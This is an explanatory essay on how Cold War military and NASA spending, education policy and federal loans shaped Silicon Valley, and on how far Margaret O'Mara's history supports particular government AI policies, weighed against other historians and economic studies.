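# Cold War Defense Funding of Silicon Valley as a Precedent for Government AI Policy

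## How did Cold War money build Silicon Valley, on O'Mara's account?

Silicon Valley is the technology region in and around Santa Clara County, California, south of San Francisco. Before the Second World War, the county mainly grew fruit, especially prunes. By the 1970s it had so many makers of silicon chips that a writer named it after them, and its companies later led in personal computers, the internet and social media. During the Cold War, the federal government spent heavily on missiles, satellites and the research behind them, and a good deal of that money went to the Valley. People debating government AI policy now cite this spending as a precedent, including founders of defense tech companies, the newer and mostly venture-funded firms that sell software, AI and weapons to the military.

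Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, has done much to bring this history to general readers. She worked on economic policy in the Clinton White House and for Vice President Al Gore before turning to history. Her first book, *Cities of Knowledge* (2005), is about universities as economic engines of the Cold War. *The Code: Silicon Valley and the Remaking of America* (2019) covers the Valley's history from the 1940s to Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and disputes the belief, common in the Valley, that entrepreneurs built the industry without the state.

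O'Mara had planned a dissertation on federal help for poor regions in the 1950s, but found that the largest federal influence on local economies was military spending, as she recalled in History News Network's *Investigating Technology and the Remaking of America*. Silicon Valley's origins fit poorly with the usual meaning of industrial policy, which is deliberate government action to build up particular industries. No president ever announced a science city in northern California, she remarked in Nextgov's *How Silicon Valley Maintains its Competitive Edge*. The federal government wanted weapons and spacecraft, and the region grew around its orders for them.

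Most of the money came through R&D contracts, which pay firms or universities to do research and development, and procurement, which is the purchase of finished goods or services, such as chips for a missile. Together they made a state-industry partnership, meaning any lasting arrangement in which government funds, buys from, part-owns or directs private technology firms, though in the Valley it mostly did the first two.

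### Stanford and Lockheed

Frederick Terman, the dean who built up Stanford's engineering program, grew up in Palo Alto as the son of a Stanford professor and studied at MIT under Vannevar Bush, who helped shape American science policy. In the 1940s Terman wrote to a colleague that Stanford had a chance to rank with Harvard or MIT. He expected heavy federal spending on science and wanted Stanford to be ready for it. Stanford reworked its curriculum, built large laboratories, and concentrated on a few specialized engineering programs that its leaders called "steeples of excellence". It also courted industry by offering to train the engineers that electronics firms needed. O'Mara points out that a private university could eliminate whole departments to make room for such changes, which a public one could not or should not do.

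Stanford's income from government contracts and federal grants rose from less than $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960, according to Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War*.

Besides paying for research, a military electronics contract could bring work to nearby factories and help support unrelated university departments. Blank's *The Secret History of Silicon Valley Part X* describes the routine at Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory. The laboratory built a prototype and gave it to a military laboratory for evaluation, and the military then hired companies to make the device in volume. Sometimes a branch of the services contracted with Stanford directly, and Stanford worked with local contractors to build the equipment. The government also reimbursed Stanford's overhead, the indirect costs of running a laboratory, and the university could spend that money on academic programs with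 no military purpose.

Knowledge moved between Stanford and industry in both directions. Stanford's provost sent a junior faculty member, James Gibbons, to work at Shockley Semiconductor, a young company near the campus, to learn how to fabricate silicon devices and bring the techniques back. The economist David Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, uses this example to argue that, with few exceptions, university researchers played a modest role in the early inventions of the semiconductor industry. Stanford mainly supplied the chip makers with trained people.

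Lockheed, an aircraft maker from southern California, also drew engineers and companies to the Valley. It opened a missile and space operation in Sunnyvale, a few miles from Stanford, in 1956. O'Mara attributes the move to the Defense Department's policy of encouraging large contractors to spread out their plants so that one Soviet bomb could not destroy everything, a reason unrelated to the Valley's talents. Lockheed hired thousands of electrical engineers to design missiles and classified satellites, and East Coast electronics companies then opened laboratories nearby to recruit from the same workforce. By O'Mara's account, Lockheed remained the Valley's biggest employer through the 1980s, though few outsiders noticed because its staff could not talk about their work.

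### The first buyer of chips

Eight employees of Shockley's company left in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, which is an example of how procurement worked. Fairchild's most important product was the integrated circuit, or chip, a single piece of silicon that holds several transistors (tiny electronic switches) and the connections between them. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a working version by hand in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to manufacture one in 1959.

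At first almost nobody wanted integrated circuits. Computer History Museum's *1962* explains that the early chips were slow, did the work of only a few components each, and cost far more than the transistors they replaced. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against using them in its new line of computers. But chips suited missiles and spacecraft, which had tight limits on weight and power. In 1961 Texas Instruments showed the Air Force a demonstration computer in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 separate components.

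Two decisions in 1962 moved chips into large-scale production. The MIT laboratory designing the guidance computer for the Apollo Moon missions chose a Fairchild chip for the computer's logic. Each computer used about 4,000 chips, according to the Computer History Museum (2017). The Air Force chose chips for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile, and Texas Instruments won the contract to develop them.

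The economist John Tilton later calculated these purchases' share of the market. Slomovic's RAND Corporation paper, *Anteing Up* (1988), reprints his figures. The government figures, which are Tilton's estimates for the first three years, cover chips made for the military, NASA and three other federal agencies. The last column is the total minus government purchases.

| Year | All chip shipments ($ million) | To the federal government ($ million) | Government share | To everyone else ($ million) |
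|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

The government's purchases rose every year, but its share fell because other buyers' purchases grew faster. The exact timing is less certain than the table suggests, because another series, which Mowery prints, puts the government's share in 1965 at 55 percent. Both series start at 100 percent and fall steeply.

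Prices came down over the same years. Electronics World (1965) put the average chip price at $20 in 1963 and projected $1 by 1970, and one simple Fairchild circuit already sold for 99 cents when the article appeared. The learning curve links the orders to the prices. Chips were hard to make, and makers got better with practice. Tilton found that each doubling of cumulative output, the total number of chips made to date, cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent, so costs roughly halved every two or three doublings. If prices track costs, a fall from $20 to $1 needs between eight and fourteen doublings, which means cumulative output some 340 to 11,000 times its starting level.

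The first doublings of cumulative output take the fewest chips, but those chips are the hardest to sell because their price is highest. A maker that had produced only 1,000 chips would pass two doublings by supplying the chips for a single Apollo computer, if it could find a customer willing to pay the opening price before a commercial market existed. The military had already been such a customer in the later 1950s, when it paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private buyers did. According to Slomovic, chip suppliers also benefited from progress payments, which gave them cash before they delivered, and from military engineers, who told them in detail what was going wrong.

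In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Noyce, who worked at Fairchild, estimated that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development, most of it paid for by companies that expected to find a buyer. Commercial firms that had funded none of the work later got cheap, reliable chips. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit of research that reaches firms or people who did not pay for it. Missile designs seldom went directly into civilian products. More often, Slomovic found, suppliers used what they had learned in military production to make chips for commercial customers.

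O'Mara calls NASA the most important early customer for Valley start-ups. That seems right for Fairchild but needs correcting for the chip market as a whole. By 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of chips. The company with the contract to develop Minuteman's custom circuits was based in Texas. Federal orders created a national market, in which the Valley was one of several suppliers.

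### Students, loans and computer science

Government spending on education worked more slowly. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958. It put tens of millions of dollars into science teaching, classrooms and university curricula, and helped train a generation of scientists and engineers, many of whom moved to California. In *Silicon Valley*, a review of *The Code*, the historian Patrick McCray (2019) notes that O'Mara ranks federal support for higher education as perhaps more important to the Valley than the military's famous computer network. State money also helped by keeping tuition at the University of California close to free in the 1960s.

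O'Mara often returns to education because it helps explain who the early engineers were. The young men who came west in the 1950s were mostly middle-class, many of them on scholarships, and lacked the family connections that helped others get jobs on Wall Street. She adds that they were also white, male and native-born, which mattered a great deal at the time. Asked which ingredient in Silicon Valley's success people most overlook, she told Marketplace's *We love stories about Silicon Valley success, but what is its history?* (2019) that it was the public sector, including schools. Her example was Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, whose public high school had a computer lab in the late 1960s.

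Federal loans enlarged the supply of venture capital, which is private investment in young companies in exchange for a share of ownership. The Small Business Investment Act of 1958 created a new kind of licensed investment company that could add government-backed money to its own. O'Mara traces the program to an act of 1958, though McCray's review calls it the "Small Business Reinvestment Act" and dates it to 1960. According to McCray's summary of *The Code*, the government supplied three dollars for every dollar that investors raised, so a company with $1 million of private money could put $4 million into start-ups. If those stakes doubled in value, it could repay the $3 million and keep $5 million, before interest. Borrowing also magnified losses, but O'Mara describes a period when good investments were plentiful, and one early investor, Reid Dennis, told her it was like shooting fish in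 a barrel.

Computer science drew on a different part of the defense budget. The Pentagon founded its advanced research agency, ARPA, in 1958 and later renamed it DARPA. ARPA is best known for paying for the ARPANET, the computer network that preceded the internet. O'Mara puts as much weight on its support for universities. The agency became, and in her view remains, the main source of money for leading computer science departments such as Stanford's. Its grants produced research and also trained students, who went to work for companies. The Valley took decades to benefit. Boston was the center of American computing in the early Cold War, while the Valley specialized in small electronics and communications equipment. Those turned out to be the right skills when the internet opened to business in the 1990s.

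By then much of the government's help came through immigration, tax and regulatory policy rather than direct spending. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 ended quotas that had shut out most of Asia, and immigrants from India, China and Taiwan became a large part of the Valley's workforce and founded many of its companies. Hackford (2019), reporting on a public discussion with O'Mara in *The Valley and the “Swamp”*, writes that changes to investment rules and capital gains taxes in the 1970s released more money for venture funds. In the early 1980s Jobs spent two weeks in Washington lobbying for a tax break on computers given to schools. Congress did not pass it, but California did, and Apple's computers filled the state's classrooms. In the 1990s Gore led the writing of rules that left internet companies lightly regulated. O'Mara considers that restraint a government choice too.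 It allowed social media companies to grow, with consequences she thinks few people could have foreseen.

### How the government spent the money

O'Mara attributes Silicon Valley's growth to the way the federal government spent defense money, not simply to the amount. "It was how it spent it that mattered," she told the political scientist Henry Farrell in an interview for Good Authority. The money was decentralized and competitive, and it went to private contractors and universities instead of staying inside government laboratories. In a podcast conversation published as Literary Hub's *Margaret O'Mara*, she compared this approach to a sandbox. Government built the box and put in the sand, then let academics and business people build what they liked, fail, and try again. Other countries, she said, have spent heavily on centrally directed research parks without producing the same start-up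 culture.

O'Mara makes that last comparison in conversation and does not try to measure it there. The history of the chip gives it some support. In the 1950s the Army, Navy and Air Force each ran a program to shrink electronic circuits, using different technical approaches. The Army alone spent $26 million on its version between 1957 and 1963. The integrated circuit fitted none of these programs. But the services had made clear that they would buy a smaller circuit from whoever produced one, and Kilby's employer, Texas Instruments, spent its own money in the hope of winning the orders. Once Kilby had a working device, the Air Force gave the company a $1.15 million contract to develop it, while continuing to pursue the approach it already favored. A single office committed to one design might have found it harder to fund an alternative.

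O'Mara's description of decentralized, competitive spending fits chip purchases much better than research contracts. Mowery reports that in 1959 newer semiconductor firms, including Fairchild and Texas Instruments, made 63 percent of the industry's sales but received only 22 percent of federal R&D contracts. The research money went mostly to established electronics companies. Procurement was far more open. The American military would place large orders with a firm that had barely sold to it before, while European defense ministries kept to their usual suppliers.

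Military buyers also required a "second source" for each chip, a separate American company able to make an identical part, so that one supplier's troubles could not delay a missile. To comply, firms had to hand over designs and enough manufacturing knowledge for the other company to make a working copy. As a result, competitors steadily exchanged know-how, and a start-up with a promising chip could reassure nervous customers by licensing it to a larger firm.

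Spending through private organizations also hid the source of the money, which O'Mara thinks partly explains how the Valley sees itself. Companies paid the engineers, universities trained the students, and Lockheed's work was secret. O'Mara told Literary Hub that many people in the industry were unaware of how much government money supported their work.

McCray judges the Valley's executives more harshly than O'Mara does. By the mid-1960s, Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard was giving speeches in praise of free enterprise while the Valley's companies took federal contracts, and McCray believes that executives like him deliberately obscured that fact. Ed Zschau, who was elected to Congress from a Valley district in 1982, claimed that its industries had "never asked for government help." Jobs told the Clinton White House in 1996 that the Valley did not traditionally look for handouts,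 though he had gone to Washington some years earlier to lobby for a tax break. O'Mara's explanation fits an engineer who bought cheap chips in 1968 without asking why they were cheap better than it fits the people who signed the federal contracts.

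## How much of Silicon Valley's success did defense money cause?

Contracts, budgets and sales records prove that defense money went to Silicon Valley, but people who cite the precedent usually claim more than that. Some claim that the Valley would not have become a center of technology without the money. Others write as if the money was enough by itself, so that any government that spent the same way could expect a similar result.

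A single region that received similar defense money and did much less well would show that the money was not enough on its own. Whether it was necessary is harder to settle, because nobody can observe the 1950s without the Cold War. A historian can look for a similar region that grew without defense money, or try to show that no other buyer would have paid for the same products at the time. Economists usually ask the narrower question of how much an extra dollar of government research money adds to private research or to productivity.

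The early chip market is the best evidence that federal money was necessary, since the government was at first the only buyer. But it supports only the limited claim that without missiles and Apollo, cheap chips would have come later, and perhaps from somewhere other than California. Civilian customers were buying most chips by the late 1960s, and some company would probably have learned to make them cheaply eventually.

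O'Mara does not claim that the money was sufficient. According to *How Silicon Valley Broke the Economy*, a review of *The Code* in The Nation, the book shows that early companies also relied on young engineers who wanted to live in California, venture capitalists, and local lawyers and builders who adapted to the industry's habits. O'Mara and other scholars disagree mostly about how much the federal money mattered.

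### Entangled causes

In his review, McCray writes that academic historians already knew about the government's role, though it may surprise the general readers for whom O'Mara wrote. He accepts that O'Mara may be right that federal money underwrote the Valley, but objects that the causes of its success are "profoundly entangled with one another." Military orders gave local companies work, the companies sent people to teach at Stanford, and Stanford trained the engineers who helped win the next orders. Because each strengthened the others, a historian cannot calculate how much of the Valley's success would have remained without one of them.

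The loop also has no obvious starting date. McCray notes that Leland Stanford, who founded the university, made a fortune in railroads he could not have built without federal support. If that support counts, federal help was necessary to Silicon Valley, but this help had nothing to do with defense.

McCray also criticizes O'Mara's comparison of the Valley to the Galápagos Islands, whose isolation allowed unusual species to evolve. He counts more than 30 comparisons to islands or ecosystems in her book. He argues that the Valley was never isolated and that O'Mara's own evidence shows this. Shockley Semiconductor, the company Fairchild's founders left, was part of Beckman Instruments in southern California. IBM ran its San Jose operation from New York, and many investors came from other states. Near the end of the book, O'Mara herself describes the Valley as the hub of a supply chain that runs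 from China to Israel.

Adding up the defense dollars that arrived in Santa Clara County would miss some effects of federal spending. For example, when an MIT laboratory chose Fairchild's chip for the Apollo computer, a federal contract in Massachusetts produced sales in California. The county total would also miss how research done in the Valley helped companies elsewhere.

### Boston had defense money too

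Silicon Valley is most often compared with the belt of technology companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston. That region had the defense contractor Raytheon and a group of government-funded laboratories connected with MIT. According to The New Republic's review of *The Code*, Boston looked far more likely than the Valley after the Second World War to become the country's technology capital. It had MIT and Harvard, and its entrepreneurs were closer to investors.

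AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, made the comparison famous in her book *Regional Advantage* (1994). She argued that the two regions organized work differently. Engineers in the Valley changed jobs often and traded information with friends at rival companies, and firms relied on one another as specialized suppliers. The large companies around Boston kept more work in-house and expected employees to be loyal. In her account, the Valley's looser networks helped it adapt faster when the computer market shifted in the 1980s.

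Saxenian's argument allows defense money a role at the start. According to *How Silicon Valley Came to Be* (Sturgeon 2000), her articles from the 1980s attributed the cluster of electronics companies around Stanford to Terman's vision and the military research money he attracted. The networks explain why two regions with similar beginnings later diverged.

The comparison with Boston is strong evidence that defense money was not enough to cause the Valley's success, at least if success means doing as well as the Valley did. It provides little evidence about whether the money was necessary. Boston also became a major technology center, as one would expect if defense money helped, but both places had leading engineering schools, which may have attracted the money in the first place. To test whether the money was necessary, we would need a region with good engineers and no military customers.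 McCray mentions Walmart in Arkansas and the oil companies around Houston as technology businesses that grew up far from the Valley. But they mainly used computers and did not make chips, so they do not show that a chip industry could have grown without the military.

Boston is also a problem for O'Mara's view that what mattered was how the government spent its money, because the same federal agencies paid private contractors and universities in both regions. Decentralized, competitive spending may help explain why the United States did better than countries with central plans, but it cannot easily explain why the Valley did better than Boston. O'Mara attributes that difference partly to the Valley's specialties, which later proved more useful than Boston's.

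### Radio before the Cold War

Other scholars think the usual story starts too late. Sturgeon, then at MIT, wrote his history to attack what he called the myth of "instant industrialization", the belief that the Valley went straight from orchards to advanced electronics. He traces the industry to the Federal Telegraph Company. The Stanford graduate Cyril Elwell started it in Palo Alto in 1909 to sell radio communication, about thirty years before Terman helped Hewlett and Packard start their company. Elwell bought the American rights to a Danish transmitter and asked Stanford's president and the head of its civil engineering department for money.

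Much of what people now associate with Silicon Valley was there before the Cold War. In 1910 two Danish engineers and another employee left Federal Telegraph and started the company that became the loudspeaker maker Magnavox in a Napa garage. In 1912 Lee de Forest developed a vacuum tube at Federal Telegraph's laboratory that could amplify faint signals, which later made long-distance telephone calls practical. Terman spent a summer at the company in the early 1920s. Sturgeon concludes that Terman was as much a product of the local electronics industry as he was its founder.

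The historian Christophe Lécuyer makes a related case in *Making Silicon Valley*, with more emphasis on manufacturing. Local firms learned to make difficult vacuum tubes reliably, and that skill was useful when the Valley turned to silicon. According to an article reposted by the blog Radiolawendel (2007), Lécuyer and Sturgeon both trace the Valley's culture to radio engineers who, decades before Fairchild, met in hobby clubs, borrowed one another's equipment and started new companies out of old ones.

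If radio companies had already established the industry before the Cold War, defense spending only enlarged it. That would be a reason to doubt that government contracts can quickly create a technology region. But the radio companies are a poor example of growth without the military, because the Navy was their main customer.

In 1912 Elwell took a transmitter to a naval station in Virginia for a trial against equipment from a Pittsburgh inventor's company. Elwell's transmitter kept in contact with departing ships long after the other signal had faded, and the Navy immediately ordered ten more. That August, Congress provided $1 million for a chain of wireless stations across the Pacific. According to an article on the London School of Economics blog, this money saved Elwell's company, Federal Telegraph. The business historian Stephen Adams, in *America's Overseas Empire and the Beginnings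 of Silicon Valley*, likewise finds that the company earned significant revenue only once the Navy became a major customer. Its commercial service along the Pacific coast was profitable, according to Sturgeon, but its inland stations lost money. During the First World War its workforce grew from 30 to 300. When the war ended, the Navy canceled orders and the company shrank.

The federal government even helped create the local firms' habit of cooperating. After World War I it arranged the creation of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which controlled the main radio patents and sued smaller competitors. Sturgeon suggests that Bay Area companies helped one another largely because RCA threatened them all. These companies also concentrated on instruments, components and military equipment, where RCA's patents mattered less.

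O'Mara has a reply to Sturgeon in *The Code*. According to McCray, the book covers the early radio companies and names the Navy and the Army's Signal Corps as their most reliable customers, so her history of federal involvement begins well before the Cold War. She is less convincing when she calls the Valley of the mid-1950s "merely a smaller-scale Los Angeles," a line The New Republic quotes. Sturgeon's evidence suggests that it was already more unusual than that.

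Noyce reportedly wanted military R&D contracts to stay a small part of Fairchild's budget so that the company could choose its own research. Mowery's figures, which show how little of the research money went to newer semiconductor firms, fit that preference. Fairchild was still glad to sell finished chips for Apollo. The case that chip makers needed federal money therefore depends mainly on procurement. That makes the economic evidence harder to use, because the best recent studies mostly measure research funding.

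### What economists have measured

Government research money could replace money that companies would have spent anyway (crowding out), or it could lead them to spend more of their own (crowding in). *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines which is more common in industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in individual French firms.

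A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may choose to fund industries that are about to grow. The study avoids this problem by using predicted changes in each industry's defense research. Countries raise and lower their defense budgets largely for military reasons, so these predicted changes are less likely to reflect an industry's commercial prospects.

Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research increased private research, an effect called crowding in. On average, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6 percent. The dollar amount depends on how much each side was already spending. In an industry where the government spends $10 million and companies spend $40 million, an extra $1 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $2 million to $2.4 million. The added private research also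 raised productivity, and companies in the same industry abroad increased their research in response.

These results make it more plausible that Cold War contracts drew private money into electronics. But they are averages over many industries and countries, so they cannot show what happened in one California county. The international effect also weakens the argument that local defense spending caused local growth, because the benefits of defense research can end up far from where the government spent the money.

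*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, revised December 2025) is less encouraging about defense. Fieldhouse and Mertens collected every research appropriation from 1947 to 2019 for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They read budget documents, congressional reports and newspapers to learn the reasons for 257 large changes in funding. They set aside 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus spending in a recession, and followed productivity for 15 years after the rest. Their measure, total factor productivity, is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain.

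An increase in nondefense research funding large enough to raise the government's total stock of research by 1 percent raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent, mostly after eight years or more. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that each dollar in the stock of nondefense research added roughly $1.40 to $2.10 to output every year, a return of 140 to 210 percent. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering also rose by more than 1 percent after about ten years, which fits O'Mara's emphasis on education.

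Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting productivity gain from defense research. Productivity was higher between two and eight years after a funding increase, but then fell back, and the estimates became too imprecise to tell a small loss from a small gain. Private research followed a similar path. For each dollar added to the stock of defense research, the stock of private research was 85 cents higher after about five years, but later dropped to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. This may help explain why Moretti and colleagues found a more favorable result, if their method mostly captured the earlier years. Fieldhouse and Mertens also note that studies of single firms or industries miss some of the effects on the rest of the economy.

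They offer several reasons for the difference. The military classifies much of its research, which slows its spread to civilian companies. Defense money also goes mainly to developing particular products, while nondefense money pays for more basic research. Or the benefits of defense research may take longer than 15 years to appear. The Valley, for example, took decades to profit from ARPA's support for computer science.

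This study does not settle how much defense money contributed to Silicon Valley's success. Fieldhouse and Mertens count NASA as a nondefense agency, although the Cold War was the reason for the Moon program. When they used only NASA's appropriations, productivity still rose by about 0.2 percent. So some of the federal money most important to Fairchild is in the nondefense category, which had the high returns. The study also does not measure the effect of purchases of finished chips for Minuteman missiles, which were not research spending. Finally, it measures national productivity, and a region can gain a great deal from spending that does little for the country as a whole.

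Fieldhouse and Mertens cite other economists who have studied regions directly. Gross and Sampat found that government research programs during the Second World War contributed to the growth of technology clusters afterward. Kantor and Whalley found lasting gains in manufacturing in places where NASA spent research money during the Moon program. Both findings support O'Mara's broad claim that federal research money could change a local economy, but neither shows that a place needed such money to succeed.

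### Does the manner of spending matter?

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct test of O'Mara's argument about how the government spent its money, though a modern one. It studied small research awards from the US Air Force. The Air Force traditionally described the technology it wanted in great detail, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

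In both kinds of competition, three evaluators graded each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the available budget determined the score a company needed to win. Companies just above and just below that score are much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the award. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. The economists followed them until early 2023.

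| What happened later | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No positive effect |
| At least one patent | 8.9 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Further awards from the same program | No effect | More likely |

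A gain of 12 percentage points is large when only about 7 percent of companies in the sample went on to raise venture capital. The open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months of work, compared with $150,000 for nine months for conventional awards. Conventional awards mainly helped companies win more awards, and military officials worry about firms that live on such grants without ever selling a product.

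Open competitions attracted younger companies and more companies from places like Silicon Valley, which alone could have produced the difference. But Howell and colleagues found that the effect was not confined to young or small firms, and that it also appeared among companies that had earlier applied to conventional competitions. Conventional competitions with looser descriptions also led to more patents than those with tighter ones. The economists think open awards work partly because a company can show investors that a very large customer is interested in something it already wants to sell commercially. Similarly, the prospect of military orders persuaded chip companies to spend their own money.

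The study is a limited test of O'Mara's view. Its follow-up period is short, and it covers small first awards, not the large purchases that supported Fairchild. Its result is most certain for companies that narrowly won or narrowly missed an award. Two of the economists had ties to the program's sponsor. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid government employee for the research.

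Cold War buyers also knew what they needed a device to do. They often left the method to the supplier, but they did not usually let companies propose whatever they liked. Howell and colleagues did not test that approach separately. The Navy had bought radios that way in 1909, when it asked for a system that could reach ships 3,000 miles away in any weather, which no existing equipment could do. But in 1913 it specified Federal Telegraph's type of transmitter for a station in the Panama Canal Zone, and East Coast radio companies complained that the contract shut them out.

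## What does O'Mara conclude for technology policy and for AI?

O'Mara has published very little about how government should fund, buy from or direct AI companies. The list of articles on her website, *Essays, articles, & op-eds*, runs to March 2024 and has only one essay that is clearly about AI, a comparison of the AI boom with the internet boom. O'Mara's (2024) curriculum vitae, from November of that year, adds no title on AI policy. *Speaking & media*, which lists her appearances up to November 2025, includes interviews about AI, among them a radio segment on whether the Chinese company DeepSeek would disrupt America's lead in AI and the podcast episode "Is AI the new electricity?" Neither title mentions what government should do.

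O'Mara's general views on government and the technology industry are easier to find than her views on AI. Using them to defend a particular AI policy takes further argument, and some policies need more of it than others.

### Google and the business of war

O'Mara first wrote about Silicon Valley and the military for The New York Times in October 2018, during an argument over Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyze drone video with AI. More than 4,000 Google employees had protested Google's role in the project, telling executives that the company "should not be in the business of war." In June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not seek to extend its 18-month contract when it expired in March 2019, as Harwell (2018) reported in *Google to drop Pentagon AI contract after employee objections*.

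Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it left the competition for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract, because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, described the company's relationship with the Pentagon as "quite fraught" in Wagner's *Google announces withdrawal from DoD's JEDI cloud contract* (2018).

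O'Mara's essay, "Silicon Valley Can't Escape the Business of War," came out the same month, and its title borrows the employees' phrase. Newspaper editors usually write headlines, but this one fits the history O'Mara published the next year in *The Code*, which describes how a missile maker was the Valley's largest employer for decades.

That history does not settle whether Google should have kept the Maven contract. An engineer can accept that missile programs paid for the first chips and still refuse to work on drones. Even Fairchild was reportedly selective about which military funding it accepted.

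The headline has held up well as a forecast. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, after the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell into a dispute over the use of Anthropic's models. Sharon Weinberger, editor in chief of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts these events in *Silicon Valley was never pacifist; it just followed the customers* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

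### Antitrust, regulation and China

O'Mara published three essays that bear on policy when *The Code* came out in July 2019. Two of the titles take a position. "How Antitrust Laws Can Save Silicon Valley," in The Washington Post, presents antitrust enforcement as good for the industry. "Letting the Internet Regulate Itself Was a Good Idea — In the 1990s," in The New York Times, implies that the light rules Gore helped write had outlived their purpose. The third title, "Silicon Valley Can Still Beat China," in Bloomberg Businessweek, is optimistic about competition with China but names no policy. None of the titles mentions AI.

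The early chip industry gives the antitrust position some support. The military required a second source for each chip. Although this was a purchasing rule rather than antitrust law, it also stopped a single supplier from controlling an important product.

O'Mara returned to regulation in a Los Angeles Times column of March 2025, which Gulf Today reprinted. She said that low taxes and deregulation, which people think of as the absence of government, "are government decisions" that deliberately favored the technology industry. By the same reasoning, leaving AI companies alone would be a policy too, and its supporters would have to defend its results. This inference stays close to what O'Mara has said, but her remarks give much less support to any particular AI law, because her point is only that government cannot avoid choosing.

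O'Mara appeared at the Computer History Museum in 2019 with Tom Kalil, a former White House science official. According to Hackford, Kalil, not O'Mara, said that China intended to dominate technology and that the Valley had to respond. Kalil wanted the United States to preserve the free movement of people and capital, and urged technologists to stay involved with government whatever their politics. O'Mara's history of immigrant founders supports the case for the free movement of people. It provides less evidence on whether a rivalry with China would produce another boom. Hackford raises that possibility, and also the possibility that the rivalry would set employees against employers, as happened at Google.

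### Can a government plan the next Silicon Valley?

O'Mara's January 2022 essay for WIRED was titled "The Secret to Building the Next Silicon Valley," but in interviews she has been wary of simple recipes. In a Q&A on the history website Bunk, she said that famous breakthroughs depend on a "cast of thousands," public policies, and public education. She added that government often becomes a catalyst in ways that are "perhaps not consciously intended," and called this part of the magic.

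That remark is a problem for people who cite the precedent to support industrial policy. The Valley's growth was a side effect of Cold War spending, whereas such growth would be the goal of a program to build up American AI companies. O'Mara's history more directly supports the government buying AI that it has a use for, as the Air Force did with small, light circuits. Even then, a new industry might not follow.

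But chance is only part of her account. Few people planned the effects of the weapons spending, while the tax and regulatory policies of later decades were, in her words to the Los Angeles Times, made "very deliberately so." Government can also pay for education and basic research without knowing which companies will benefit. Of the policies people might draw from her work, funding education and research follows most directly, because government would be repeating what she says it did before. Such funding also takes a long time to produce results, as ARPA's support for computer science did.

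O'Mara (2020), in *Everyone Wanted To Be Silicon Valley*, predicted that the Valley and Seattle would be around for quite a while but that other places, technologies and "business and political systems" would eventually overtake them, as happened to ancient Athens, Renaissance Florence, industrial Manchester and Detroit. If she is right, a policy of protecting today's leading companies may be the wrong way to protect American innovation.

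### From start-ups to giants

By late 2022 O'Mara was writing about an industry that was powerful in its own right. Her Foreign Affairs essay "The World Tech Made" reviewed three books critical of Silicon Valley. In the opening, which appears in History News Network's *Can Silicon Valley Be Redeemed?*, she notes that the top ten firms in the Fortune 500 in 1968 included one computer company, IBM. In 2022 six of the world's ten most valuable corporations were American computer hardware and software companies, and she considered the electric car maker Tesla closely related to them.

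The essay lists the costs of this growth, including the collection of personal data, the spread of disinformation on social media, and mobile apps that rely on underpaid workers. One of the three books, *Dignity in a Digital Age*, is by Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. He proposes spreading technology jobs to more places and reforming the industry's rules. O'Mara writes that all three books offer fresh takes on a well-worn subject, which praises Khanna's book without endorsing his program.

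O'Mara addressed AI directly in 2023, when chatbots such as ChatGPT were new to the public. In a Washington Post article excerpted by History News Network, she said that every new wave of technology since the first digital computers had produced the same mixture of euphoria and alarm. She expected AI to automate some everyday tasks, eliminate some kinds of jobs, and solve some problems while making others worse. But it "isn't going to be the singular force that changes everything," she said. Her prediction was about AI as it stood in 2023, and it would be unfair to quote it as her opinion of the much more capable models that have appeared since.

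Her main worry in that article was an "AI arms race" between Microsoft and Google, which were competing to be first with an AI search engine. When companies try to move that fast, she said, "that's when things get broken." The phrase now often refers to a race between the United States and China. People who fear losing that race usually want government to help companies go faster, whereas O'Mara worried that they were already going too fast. She also said that how a company designs, releases and markets a chatbot affects how much harm people can do with it. Someone who favors regulation could build on that, though she did not propose a rule.

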